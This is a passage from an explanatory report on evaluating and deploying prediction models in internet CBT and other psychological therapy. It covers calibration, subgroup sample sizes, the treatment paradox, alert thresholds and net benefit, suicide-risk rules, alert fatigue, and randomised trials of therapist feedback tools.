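In *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024) pooled results from 28 models for mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders. The average AUC or similar measure was a fair 0.72, but the interval ran from 0.46 to 0.89, so a buyer can't infer from a good average that a model will work locally. Models for depression did worse than the others.

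Before Anna's service could check the accuracy of Stockholm's models, it would need to supply the data they use. The models take MADRS-S scores, but her service uses the PHQ-9. Schefft and colleagues converted scores with published tables, but conversion adds error. The register data would be harder to replace, since few other countries could supply it.

### Check that a 40% risk means 40%

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In this invented example, two services use the same model to predict treatment failure, and each has 100 patients at every level of predicted risk.

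| Predicted risk | Expected failures | Failures at service A | Failures at service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 27 | 35 |
| 40% | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| 60% | 60 | 69 | 55 |
| 80% | 80 | 86 | 65 |
| All 400 patients | 200 | 232 | 200 |

At service A, every prediction is too low, as can happen when a service starts accepting sicker patients. The AUC there is 0.75, the same as it would be if all the probabilities were right, so a report that gives only the AUC would not show the problem. If staff phone patients whose predicted risk is 50% or more, they will leave out 100 patients whose predicted risk is 40% but whose real risk is 50%.

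At Service B, the model predicts the total number of failures correctly, but its predictions for individual patients are too extreme. Overfitting often causes this. Patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of 65%. The AUC is only 0.63.

Service A can correct its predictions without retraining the model by multiplying every patient's odds of failure by 1.5, which turns a prediction of 40% into 50%. Service B can pull its predictions towards the average, which makes the probabilities match the observed rates but doesn't make the model any better at ranking patients by risk. Both corrections need data from a few hundred recent patients with known outcomes.

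Developers can damage calibration by giving rare events extra weight in training, as Haley did. If 4% of patients deteriorate and the developer weights them to balance the other 96%, a patient with average risk will get a predicted risk of about 50%. Kravchenko and colleagues used much smaller weights and corrected the probabilities afterwards.

A calibration check also needs enough patients. Kravchenko and colleagues sorted their patients into ten groups by predicted risk, with only about 36 of the later patients in each. The observed share in a group that small can easily be 16 percentage points off by chance. This makes the shape of the calibration curve much less certain than their finding that the predictions were too optimistic overall.

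### Check each group of patients, if it is large enough

A model can work well on average but badly for men, older patients or people who answer in a second language. Calculating sensitivity and calibration separately for each group can reveal this, but the results are unreliable if few people in the group had the event. Meehan and colleagues cite a recommendation to validate a model on more than 100 patients with the event. The table shows why, using a model with a true sensitivity of 70%. The margin is the range within which the measured sensitivity would fall 95% of the time.

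| Patients in the group who deteriorated | Margin around 70% | Group size needed if 4% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±28 points | 250 |
| 25 | ±18 points | 625 |
| 50 | ±13 points | 1,250 |
| 100 | ±9 points | 2,500 |
| 200 | ±6 points | 5,000 |

If a minority makes up 5% of patients, a service would need records of 50,000 people to find 100 deteriorations in that group. Even with 100 deteriorations in each group, a comparison between two groups has a margin of about 13 points and would miss most moderate differences. Treatment failure happens to about half of patients, so a group of 200 is enough to get 100 events, which is another practical reason to predict failure.

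Few published test sets are large enough. If each disorder had the same outcomes in the later group as in the whole sample, Kravchenko and colleagues' test set included about 94 patients with panic disorder, of whom only about 18 did not improve. A better way to check whether the model relied only on panic disorder's good response to treatment is to retrain it without those patients. When the researchers did this, the regression's AUC fell from 0.732 to 0.693, so it kept most of its ability to rank patients.

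A small service can pool several years of data, or ask the vendor for results from all its customers. It should publish the number of events next to each group's result. If a group has only 12 events, it is too early to tell whether the model works for them, which isn't the same as finding no difference between groups.

### When helping patients distorts the data

All the checks so far treat past outcomes as the truth about how sick patients were, but treatment also affected those outcomes. When therapists notice that a patient looks unwell, they phone or write more often, and some of these patients recover as a result. Warning signs therefore look less dangerous in the records than they are, which is known as the treatment paradox.

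Suppose 200 former patients looked unwell in week 4. Without extra help, treatment would have failed for 60% of them. Their therapists gave extra help to 150, which lowered the failure rate to 36%.

| | Patients | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra help | 150 | 36% | 54 |
| No extra help | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| All | 200 | 42% | 84 |

A model trained on these records will give such patients a 42% risk, which is correct if their therapists carry on as before. But if the service flags only risks above 50%, and therapists take the missing flag to mean they needn't phone, treatment will fail for 120 of the next 200 such patients instead of 84.

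The problem gets worse once staff act on the model's alerts. Suppose the model correctly flags 100 patients with a 60% risk, and phone calls reduce that risk to 36%. The records will show 64 false alarms, although 24 of those patients did well only because someone phoned. A model retrained on these records would rate such patients as fairly low-risk and stop flagging them.

A wrong warning can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bad model flags 100 patients whose real risk of treatment failure is 30%. Their therapists see a dark red label, expect little and put their effort into other patients, and treatment fails for 50. In the records, the bad model has a positive predictive value of 50%, compared with 36% for the good one. In the extreme case, a service ends online treatment for every flagged patient and records the course as failed, so every flag appears correct.

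No statistic calculated from such records alone can separate the model's accuracy from the effect of what staff did. A service has several ways to deal with this:

- **Run the model silently first.** For a few months, the model makes forecasts that nobody sees, and the service compares them with outcomes. Therapists still give their usual help, so this measures who does badly under usual care, which is what a service needs to know if it plans to add help on top.
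- **Hide some flags at random after launch.** A service needs some hidden flags anyway, to allow for regression to the mean. If it hides one in five, 500 flags will include 100 that no therapist saw. With a real risk of 60%, the share of those patients whose treatment fails will be within about 10 points of it. These patients still get ordinary care, and alerts about suicidal thoughts should never be part of the experiment.
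- **Record what staff do.** If the log shows who got extra calls, a developer can estimate risk with and without them. The estimate is only as good as the record of why therapists chose those patients, and they often act on impressions they never write down.
- **Learn from randomised trials.** Schefft and colleagues could estimate outcomes with and without internet CBT because chance had decided who got it. Few trials have varied the extra help that a flag triggers, so a service may have to run its own.

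Bjurner and colleagues are running a trial in which patients, therapists and assessors don't know who is in which group. The researchers know of no earlier trial of such tools or of routine monitoring that blinded all three.

### What the guidelines ask, and how published models rate

Two guidelines cover most of these checks. One of them, TRIPOD+AI, is a reporting checklist with 27 main items. Researchers should state who the model is for, when they collected the data, how they handled missing values, and how many patients and events each analysis included. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and give enough detail for others to run the model or explain why that isn't possible. A badly designed study can still meet all these requirements if the researchers describe its faults openly.

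PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging the quality of a study. It has 16 questions about how the developers built the model and 18 about how they tested it, covering the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Several match the checks above on whether the predictors would have been available at the time of the forecast, whether the researchers avoided leakage, whether they repeated every step of development during cross-validation, and whether they assessed calibration as well as discrimination. Separate ratings cover applicability, meaning whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the buyer's own. A technically excellent model can still rate poorly on applicability, for example if it needs data from Swedish registers.

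Meehan and colleagues assessed 308 published models with the 2019 version of PROBAST and judged 94.5% to be at high risk of bias, usually because of the analysis. The median number of events per variable was about four among models with enough information to calculate it. Only 22% of models had been tested for calibration, and 20% had been externally validated. Of the 49 models with an AUC from both development and external validation, 38 had a lower AUC on the new patients. The other 11 had an equal or higher AUC, but only four of them had more than 100 events in the new sample.

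That review covers work up to September 2020, but later reviews report little improvement. Burghoorn and colleagues looked only at studies with an external validation. Of these 28 studies, only two were of low concern for both bias and applicability, and only 11 reported calibration. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) found a smaller share of studies at low risk of bias than two earlier reviews, which found 22 to 25%. In *A review of the application of digital phenotyping* (2026), which covers depression around childbirth, nine of the 11 studies rated had a high risk of bias in their analysis. *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder* (2026) examines three models of long-term outcomes, including one for remission after internet CBT. None of the three was tested on independent patients.

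A model with a high risk of bias may still be useful, but its reported accuracy could be wrong, and such models have usually been less accurate when researchers tested them on new patients. A buyer's cheapest protection is to ask the vendor for a frozen copy of the model, run it and the two simple forecasts on the service's own completed treatments, and compare the results.

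## Setting alerts and deciding what each one triggers

Suppose Anna's service has found a model that predicts outcomes for its own former patients better than the simple forecasts do. The model gives each current patient a predicted risk, and the service must decide how high that risk has to be before someone acts, and what that person does. It has to decide both together, because it can accept far more false alarms if each alert leads to a short message than if each leads to an hour on the phone.

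### One model, two workloads

The table shows how a model with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity performs among 1,000 patients. The 7% rate is close to the share of patients who deteriorated under usual care in Delgadillo and colleagues' trial, and the 50% rate is close to the failure rate at the Stockholm clinic.

| | 7% deteriorate | 50% fail to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the event | 70 | 500 |
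| Correct flags | 49 | 350 |
| False flags | 186 | 100 |
| All flags | 235 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 21% | 78% |
| Missed patients | 21 | 150 |
| Risk among patients without a flag | 2.7% | 27% |

The therapist time each flag takes up depends on the response. The best figures come from the trial that tested the Stockholm group's insomnia classifier, *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures* (Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues, 2019). Therapists phoned flagged patients for about 30 minutes to find out what was going wrong, then mostly added phone support, reminders or printed materials. They spent 69 minutes more on each of these patients than on patients in standard treatment, or about 14 minutes a week for the remaining five weeks. These figures exclude time spent posting materials and making unanswered calls.

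At 69 minutes each, 235 flags would take about 270 hours and 450 flags about 515 hours. The service would spend 5.5 hours for each deteriorating patient it reached and 1.5 hours for each patient who was failing to improve.

### What a missed case is worth

Staff hours alone can't set the cut-off, because making no phone calls would always take the least time. The service also needs to consider the harm of missing someone. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively whenever the risk is 10% or more accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer they treat properly, which means they consider a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Clinicians from several countries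 suggested thresholds from 5%, which means accepting up to 19 false alarms per cancer, to 40%, which means accepting up to three false alarms for every two cancers.

A therapy service can estimate its own threshold from staff time:

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{hours per flagged patient}}{\text{share of failures prevented} \times \text{hours worth spending per prevented failure}}$$

Suppose extra help takes 1.15 hours (69 minutes) and prevents failure in one of every four patients who would otherwise fail. If managers would spend up to 10 hours to prevent one failed treatment, perhaps because many of these patients come back for a second course, the alert threshold is a predicted failure risk of 1.15 / (0.25 × 10) = 46%. If they would spend 20 hours, it falls to 23%.

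The service can then check whether the flags are worth using. Net benefit counts the correct flags and subtracts the false ones, weighted by how much a false alarm matters:

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{correct flags} - \text{false flags} \times \frac{\text{threshold}}{1 - \text{threshold}}$$

Here is the result per 1,000 patients when half of them fail to improve.

| Threshold | Phone flagged patients | Phone everyone | Phone nobody |
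|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 265 | 74 | 0 |
| 23% | 320 | 351 | 0 |

If the service considers a call worthwhile at a risk of 46% or more, using the flags is as good as finding 265 failing patients with no false alarms, and much better than phoning everyone. If the threshold is 23%, phoning everyone is better, because even patients without a flag have a 27% risk. The flags are therefore useful only if the threshold is between 27% and 78%. For deterioration, the range is 3% to 21%.

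With a model that outputs probabilities, unlike these fixed flags, the service can lower the cut-off to 23% and flag more people. Van Calster and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis, which calculates net benefit over the whole range of thresholds that clinicians find reasonable. The calculation also depends on the assumption that the calls work. When Pihlaja and colleagues offered scheduled calls to patients who had not been selected for risk, symptoms improved no more than without calls, so phoning everyone may be less attractive than it looks here.

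Some services don't have enough staff time to help every patient above the threshold they would choose. With 300 spare hours, Anna's service could give extra help to about 260 patients. It should pick the 260 with the highest predicted risk, and managers can count how many others were above the threshold but got no extra help.

Two common shortcuts skip this reasoning. One is to choose the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy. This treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which according to Van Calster and colleagues is almost never true in medicine, and it sets the threshold at the base rate. That means accepting 13 false alarms per correct flag for deterioration and one for treatment failure, regardless of the burden of a call. The other shortcut is to require a fixed sensitivity, such as 90%, without deciding whether the resulting number of false alarms, which depends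 on the model and the base rate, is acceptable.

### The 67% benchmark

Developers in this field often cite a minimum balanced accuracy of 67%. This figure comes from Forsell and colleagues, who reasoned that the insomnia classifier must have been accurate enough because it had been part of a successful trial. The classifier's results below are for the 199 patients who received standard treatment and had a known outcome.

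| | Treatment failed | Treatment succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (predicted to fail) | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Green (predicted to succeed) | 34 | 115 | 149 |

Sensitivity was 48% (32 of 66) and specificity was 86% (115 of 133), which average to 67%. The published balanced accuracy is also 67%, so it follows the usual definition, the average of sensitivity and specificity. However, the paper's text defines balanced accuracy as the average of two predictive values, the share of red patients who failed (64%) and the share of green patients who succeeded (77%), which would give 71%.

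The 67% probably also understates this classifier's balanced accuracy. It had flagged 102 patients as red, and the researchers randomly gave half of them adapted treatment. They rightly left this half out of the accuracy test, since the extra help could have changed the outcome, but they kept all the green patients. The table therefore includes only half of the red patients. Doubling the red counts to 64 and 36 corrects for this and gives a sensitivity of 65%, a specificity of 76% and a balanced accuracy of about 71%. A new model with a balanced accuracy of 68% would pass the 67% benchmark but may still be less accurate than this classifier.

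Even a corrected figure wouldn't be a universal minimum, because the trial tested one classifier with one kind of help and can't show that a less accurate classifier would have failed. The 95% confidence interval around the 67% is 61% to 74%. The classifier also relied on therapists' ratings of things like the patient's activity and attitude to homework in 165 of the 199 cases, so a fully automatic model with the same accuracy might make different mistakes.

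Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure the workload that alerts create. A model with 48% sensitivity and 86% specificity would flag 164 of 1,000 patients if 7% deteriorate. If the two percentages were swapped, balanced accuracy would still be 67%, but the model would flag 544 patients.

Forsell and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy a service needs depends on the consequences of both kinds of error and on whether staff can change the treatment. Internet CBT starts with so little therapist contact that adding more is easy, which may not be true elsewhere. The only earlier benchmark they found was a 1983 study in which doctors deciding on things like biopsies and cancer treatment were willing to act on predictions that were about 65% likely to be correct.

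### What each colour means in Stockholm

The tool that Bjurner and colleagues are testing predicts a patient's final symptom score, compares it with cut-offs based on former patients, and assigns one of four colours. Green means the predicted score is typical of patients whose treatment succeeded. Light red means it falls in the milder half of scores among patients whose treatment failed, and dark red means it falls in the worse half. Yellow means the forecast is too uncertain to use.

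| Colour | What the therapist does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Replies more briefly, encourages independent work and sticks to the main diagnosis | 10 minutes a week on average |
| Yellow | Follows the usual manual | 15 minutes a week on average |
| Light red | Sends a message and a questionnaire about possible problems, then proposes a changed plan in writing | Limited extra time |
| Dark red | Phones as soon as possible for a structured interview, then agrees a changed plan with the supervisor | More extra time than for light red |

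When a patient is light red and the questionnaire shows no obvious problem, the therapist can wait if the supervisor agrees. If the patient is still light red one or two weeks later, the therapist must change something.

Every patient is yellow for the first two weeks, because early forecasts are unstable. After that, a patient stays yellow if the interval around the forecast crosses the boundary between success and failure. The researchers set the intervals so that about 88% of former patients would have been yellow in week 3 and none in week 7. Anna could easily still be yellow in week 4. A therapist could do little with a result that came only in week 10, so the cutoff is week 7, even though forecasts don't suddenly become reliable then.

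The therapist can also look at three graphs. The first shows the weekly scores, the forecast with its two ranges, and a dashed line for the score that would count as success. The second compares the patient's activity with that of former patients at the same point, and the third shows how the forecast has changed from week to week. The manual bases its instructions on the colour alone, and the graphs provide background.

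The researchers calibrated the tool to show about as many red patients as green ones, because about half of former patients' treatments had failed. As they describe it, the calculation doesn't include staff time or the harm of missing a patient whose treatment will fail. A service that copied the cut-offs would therefore also take on the workload they create. A therapist with 30 patients could have about 15 on red. If each of those took 14 extra minutes a week, as in the insomnia trial, the therapist would need three and a half extra hours a week.

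### When the therapist disagrees

Therapists in the Stockholm trial can overrule the colour. If a dark red patient is motivated and doing all the exercises correctly, the therapist can continue as planned after consulting the supervisor, but must record the decision and keep watching the patient. The phone interview is compulsory even if the therapist thinks it is unnecessary. (The protocol contradicts itself on what follows. One passage requires some change to the treatment of every dark red patient, while this example allows none.)

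Therapists tend to be optimistic, so if they could cancel every warning they disagreed with, they would probably cancel many correct ones. Letting them add care freely, but asking for a second opinion before they withhold it, guards against that.

Therapists can also trust a tool too much. They may skim a worrying homework report because the patient's label is green, or take a red label as proof that a patient can't be helped. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish internet CBT clinic while they tried out a model that suggested which of four treatments suited each patient. The patient records were invented. The psychologists found the model easier to trust when it showed its uncertainty and listed the patient's answers for and against its suggestion. They would accept it for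 low-risk tasks, such as preparing for an intake interview, if something flagged suicide risk. They also wanted regular data on its performance.

The study measured how much clinicians felt they could trust the model, but not whether they noticed its mistakes. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can make matters worse by encouraging people to rely on a model or by confirming what they already believe. A service can test for over-reliance by asking therapists to write down their own forecast before they see the colour. If they nearly always switch to the tool's forecast, even when it turns out to be wrong, they are no longer a check on it.

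### Less time for green patients

Spending five minutes less a week on each green patient frees up less time than the red patients need. A therapist with 15 green patients would save 75 minutes a week, about a third of the three and a half hours that 15 red patients need.

With the sensitivity and specificity used earlier, 27% of patients without a flag would fail to improve, so about four of the 15 green patients would get a third less therapist time than usual while their treatment was failing. The insomnia classifier did slightly better, as treatment failed for 34 of its 149 green patients (23%). Bjurner and colleagues consider this the main risk of their tool. They tell therapists what the forecasts are based on and remind them that they can always spend more time on a green patient.

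The model runs every night, so a patient can turn from green to red, but a separate check would help if the model is wrong. For example, the service could cancel a green label whenever a patient's score passes the upper limit of the expected-response curve. It could also introduce the extra help for red patients first and leave green patients on 15 minutes until it knows how often green labels are wrong.

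Shorter replies may also affect the forecasts, because the Stockholm model's inputs include the number and length of therapists' messages, and its training data dates from before therapists had colours to guide them.

A service short of staff might do the opposite of what was done in Stockholm and give less time to patients whose treatment seems likely to fail. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn that a model used this way can harm patients and still look accurate, because patients given less time may then do worse, as predicted. They argue that researchers should judge such models by how their use affects patients' outcomes.

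### Why therapists don't mention the scores

When therapists in the Stockholm trial phone a patient flagged dark red, they describe the call as a routine check on how things are going. They ask about practical problems, time, homework, motivation and events outside treatment. They don't mention the tool, the colour or the patient's symptom scores, because the researchers don't want the call to affect how patients answer the questionnaires.

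Suppose Anna's therapist told her he was phoning because she had scored 17. If she found the call embarrassing, she might mark a few items lower next Sunday. If she enjoyed it, she might mark them higher. Either way, the service would know less about her symptoms, and the model would learn from inaccurate answers. If she marked the items lower, the drop in her score would also look like evidence that the call had worked.

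Not telling patients this is harder to defend outside a trial. Patients may ask why they are getting a call, and a service risks losing their trust if it says the call is routine when a program prompted it. In the survey *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, 53% of 500 people said they would question their clinician's assessment if an AI program that was right 80% of the time disagreed with it. A therapist who shows patients a forecast should therefore expect to explain it, including how often such forecasts are wrong.

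A workable compromise is to tell all patients at the start that staff use their answers to decide who needs more contact, and that they will never lose their treatment because of a high score. The therapist can then phone without linking the call to a particular answer. To check whether patients are adapting their answers, the service can have someone other than the therapist ask a sample of them the same questions in an interview. If questionnaire scores fall after a call but interview scores do not, the improvement may not be real.

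### A separate rule for suicide risk

When a patient reports suicidal thoughts, the clinic follows a fixed rule, whichever of the four colours the tool shows. The rule flags scores of 4 or more on item 9 of the MADRS-S and covers everyone in the Stockholm trial, including patients whose therapists don't have the tool. The trial coordinator phones each flagged patient for a structured assessment of suicide risk. Therapists also report any message that suggests a risk. The model uses item 9 only to forecast symptoms. *Feasibility, acceptability and potential effects of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy*, a Swedish study of treatment for prolonged grief, used the same cut-off. A psychologist phoned anyone who reached it and, if necessary, referred them to an emergency unit or worked out a safety plan with them.

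A machine-learning model of suicide risk is not necessarily an improvement on such a simple rule. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies with 35 million records and found these models no better than the old risk scales. In studies that followed patients over time, the models had an average specificity of 95% but a sensitivity of only 45% for suicide, so they classified more than half of the people who died as low risk. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm that needed hospital treatment. Many of the more impressive results came from studies that compared people who had harmed themselves with a chosen group who had not. Researchers in such studies decide how common the event is, which can make the predictive value look much higher than it would be in a clinic.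 Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

Most alerts for outcomes such as self-harm and suicide are false, mainly because these outcomes are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 patients in an internet service will need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year. A model with the average accuracy for this outcome (46% sensitivity and 95% specificity) would flag 521 people, of whom 23 would need that treatment, and miss the other 27. Newer methods haven't solved this. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* used a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to identify the 5% of patients at highest risk. This group included 45% of those who died by suicide in the next 180 days, but only 1.6% of the group died by suicide.

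Some researchers argue that such models can still direct scarce help to the people most likely to need it. Spittal and colleagues reply that most of the intensive help would go to people who didn't need it, and that most people who needed it would not get it. For patients treated in hospital after self-harm, they recommend assessing everyone's needs, treating the risk factors that can change and offering everyone effective aftercare.

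The fixed rule is also a poor predictor, but it doesn't need to predict anything, because someone who reports serious suicidal thoughts needs a conversation now, whether or not they would have attempted suicide. A green label should never delay that call. The rule is easy to explain and check, and retraining a model doesn't change it. But it depends on patients answering honestly, so therapists still have to read messages and ask about suicidal thoughts.

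Anna's service uses the PHQ-9, so it can't copy the Stockholm cut-off. It has to choose which answer on the PHQ-9's suicide item triggers a phone call. Judging by the Seattle research, if it phones only patients who report thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days, it could miss nearly half of suicide attempts.

### Alerts that staff ignore

Every new alert competes for therapists' attention with the ones they already get, such as those about homework and inactivity. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, a review of 44 studies, defines alert fatigue as an inadequate response to alerts because they are so frequent and burdensome. False alarms make alert fatigue worse, because if four of five deterioration flags are wrong, a therapist quickly learns that ignoring them usually has no consequences.

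The number of alerts depends heavily on the cut-off. In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020) applied a suicide-risk model to a year of mental health visits in a large Californian health system. Flagging the top 5% of scores would have produced a median of 162 alerts a day, compared with 14 for the top 1% and four for the top 0.5%. Even at the 5% cut-off, the model flagged only 41% of the suicide attempts, and 6.4% of its alerts were correct.

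When the researchers counted alerts only at each patient's first visit, the 162 alerts fell to two. Alerting only at first visits would miss patients whose risk rises later, but the drop shows how many alerts come from repeat visits by people whom staff may already know about. With weekly questionnaires, a patient can stay red for two months, so a service could send one alert when she turns red and another only if she gets worse or nobody has acted.

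Alerts that don't interrupt clinicians are easier to ignore. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two alert designs in American neurology clinics. When a model estimated a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days at 2% or more, the clinician saw either a pop-up window or a small note in the patient's record. Clinicians decided to ask about suicide in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the note. They recorded an assessment in 22% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the note, compared with 8% of similar visits a year earlier.

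If the model's estimates were right, a 2% threshold would mean accepting up to 49 false alarms for each correct one. That can be reasonable when an alert leads only to a few questions. But the average predicted risk was over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients in the following month, and the researchers found none in the medical records. They may have missed some that other hospitals treated, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin. With no recorded attempts, the trial also can't show whether the pop-ups protected anyone.

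A service therefore has to decide which alerts should interrupt someone. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* recommends making alerts more interruptive the more critical they are. In Anna's service, a serious answer on the suicide item could trigger a text message to a named person, a dark red label could go to the top of the therapist's task list, and a light red one could wait until he next opens her file. The hospital study also found that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital follow regulations, while clinicians wanted it to change what they did for patients. A count of alerts sent would satisfy the administrators, but it is more useful to also record how many alerts someone opened, how many led to a call and how many of those calls changed the treatment.

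### Who answers at the weekend

Therapists in the Stockholm trial must log in at least three times a week, but the model updates its forecasts every night, so a patient's label could turn red on Friday evening and back to green by Monday without anyone noticing. The tool records whether the therapist has seen each red label. A routine service would be safer if it kept each alert open until someone responded, even if the colour changed back.

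Leaving a red label unread over a weekend is a minor problem, since treatment failure develops over weeks. A report of suicidal thoughts is more urgent. The Stockholm coordinator monitors these flags only on weekdays, so a patient who gives a worrying answer on Friday night may not get a call until Monday. The same gap affects Anna, who fills in her questionnaires on Sundays.

A service without staff at night and at weekends can pay an on-call team to take urgent alerts, or show emergency numbers as soon as a patient gives a worrying answer. It should also tell patients plainly at what times nobody reads their answers. Each urgent alert needs a named person to handle it, a deputy, and a time limit after which it goes to a supervisor.

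The simplest step is to move the questionnaires to a weekday morning, so that most worrying answers arrive while staff are at work. This could make a model like Stockholm's less accurate, because it takes the day and time of each questionnaire as inputs. For instance, if the model learned that patients who answer late on Sundays do worse, it could no longer use that pattern once everyone switched to Tuesdays. The service would need to check the model's accuracy again.

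## Testing whether predictions improve patients' outcomes

Patients may do no better than before even if their service has an accurate model, a sensible cut-off and clear instructions for every alert. A correct forecast helps Anna only if her therapist sees it and changes what he does because of it, and if that change works.

Suppose treatment would fail for 500 of 1,000 patients, and a model flags 350 of them. If therapists act on 60% of the flags, and their help prevents a quarter of those failures, the service prevents about 52. Raising the model's sensitivity from 70% to 80% would increase that number to 60. Persuading therapists to act on 90% of flags instead would increase it to 79 without changing the model. Even perfect predictions would not prevent any failures if the extra help didn't work.

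Regression to the mean makes many flagged patients improve anyway, so their improvement doesn't show that the predictions helped. Comparisons with earlier patients can also mislead. Two studies without a randomised comparison group suggested that giving therapists feedback on progress shortens treatment, but when Delgadillo and colleagues randomised therapists to feedback or a control group, patients in both groups had about the same number of sessions.

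### Randomising therapists or patients

If a trial randomises patients, the same therapist may treat some with the tool and some without it. A therapist who learns from the tool's red signals to spot stalled treatments will also use that skill with comparison patients. Those patients then benefit too, and the trial underestimates the tool's effect. Delgadillo and colleagues avoided this by randomising therapists, so that each worked either with feedback or without it.

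That choice makes a trial less precise, because patients of the same therapist tend to have similar outcomes. The loss depends on *m*, the number of patients per therapist, and on the intracluster correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between therapists:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

In the English trial, the ICC was 0.107 for depression and therapists treated an average of 29 patients, so the design effect was about 4. The trial's 2,233 patients therefore gave an estimate of the average effect of feedback about as precise as roughly 560 individually randomised patients would have given.

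This problem is much smaller in internet treatment. Hisler, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback*, found that therapists accounted for less than 1% of the variation in outcomes of internet CBT. With 20 clients per therapist, the design effect is at most 1.2, so Anna's service could randomise therapists with only a small increase in sample size.

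*Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction and adaptation* (Lutz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan to randomise patients at a university clinic in Trier, Germany, so that every therapist treats some patients with the tools and some without. Because both groups have the same therapists, neither can do better just by having more skilled ones, but therapists may apply what they learn from the tools to the comparison patients. In Stockholm, Bjurner and colleagues randomised therapists and patients separately, then matched each patient with a therapist from the same group.

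### Red signals in the English service

Delgadillo and colleagues randomly assigned 77 volunteer therapists from eight NHS trusts, 39 to the feedback group and 38 to usual care. Most gave CBT, either face to face or as guided self-help, and six gave counselling.

All the therapists could see graphs of their patients' PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores. Only the feedback group saw the expected-response curves, with a red signal when a score passed the upper limit. This group also had 6.5 hours of training, in which they were told to go through the graph with the patient at the start of every session. If the signal was red, they were to discuss with the patient what might be getting in the way, then raise the case with their supervisor ahead of others, make a plan and use the graph to check whether it was working.

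| | Feedback | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,176 | 1,057 |
| Not on track | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Reliable improvement | 67.7% | 59.6% |
| Reliable deterioration | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| Reliable deterioration among those not on track | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Dropped out | 24.1% | 23.9% |

Across all patients, feedback had no significant effect on depression or anxiety scores. The difference in reliable improvement was also not significant after the researchers accounted for differences between therapists.

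Among the 1,288 patients who were not on track, those whose therapists had feedback ended treatment slightly less depressed. Their final PHQ-9 scores averaged 10.9, compared with 12.5 under usual care. The published effect size is small (*d* = 0.23, or 0.23 standard deviations).

Even the *d* of 0.23 probably overstates the benefit, because it matches the raw gap in final scores and does not adjust for the feedback patients starting about a point lower (14.5 against 15.5). The trial's main statistical model does adjust for this. According to its coefficients, feedback lowered the final score by about 0.8 points, or roughly 0.12 standard deviations, in patients whose depression was not on track. The 1.03 points given in the abstract is the difference between the effect on these patients and the effect on everyone else, who did very slightly worse with feedback.

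The result for deterioration is stronger. Among patients not on track, 44 of 678 reliably deteriorated with feedback and 68 of 610 without it, or about one fewer deterioration for every 21 patients flagged. These patients' functioning at work and at home also improved. Therapists received no signals about functioning, so this improvement is less likely to reflect patients merely learning how to answer the monitored questionnaires.

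However, the red signal predicted deterioration poorly. It flagged 58% of patients, although fewer than 7.5% of patients in each group deteriorated. Even under usual care, 89% of flagged patients did not reliably deteriorate. The curve puts only 10 to 19% of typical patients above a limit at any one session, but patients have several sessions and two scales, and the researchers apparently counted anyone who crossed a limit at least once. A supervisor who gave priority to every flagged patient would be prioritizing more than half the caseload.

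Everyone in the trial knew which therapists had feedback. The researchers couldn't check how closely therapists followed the instructions, and they stopped measuring outcomes at the last session, so any later benefit is unknown.

### The 74% headline

In the trial of the online feedback tool, among patients not on track, the odds of deterioration (the number who deteriorated divided by the number who didn't) were 1.73 times as high under usual care as with feedback, after adjustment for differences between therapists. This doesn't support Livernois's claim, in *Online feedback tool reduces deterioration of psychological treatment by 74%*, that the tool cut the probability of deterioration by 74%.

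The headline probably comes from reading that ratio backwards. A price that rises by 73%, from £100 to £173, has to fall by 42% to return to £100. Likewise, odds that are 73% higher without feedback are 42% lower with it. The raw rates give a similar answer, since 6.5% is about 41% less than 11.1%. The confidence interval is wide, from about 15% to 61% lower odds, and the reduction applies only to patients not on track.

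A buyer also needs to know the absolute difference, which was 4.6 percentage points among flagged patients and 3 points among all patients. In a service where only 2% of patients deteriorate, a 42% reduction would prevent deterioration in fewer than one patient in a hundred.

### What the signals cost

*Cost-effectiveness of feedback-informed psychological treatment* (Delgadillo, McMillan and colleagues, 2021) used the same trial to estimate the cost of feedback. It counted therapists' time with patients and the cost of training, including the trainer's hours, the therapists' hours away from work and £100 of expenses per training session. Usual care cost £273.50 per patient. Feedback added £15.17, with an interval from a £7 saving to a £37 increase.

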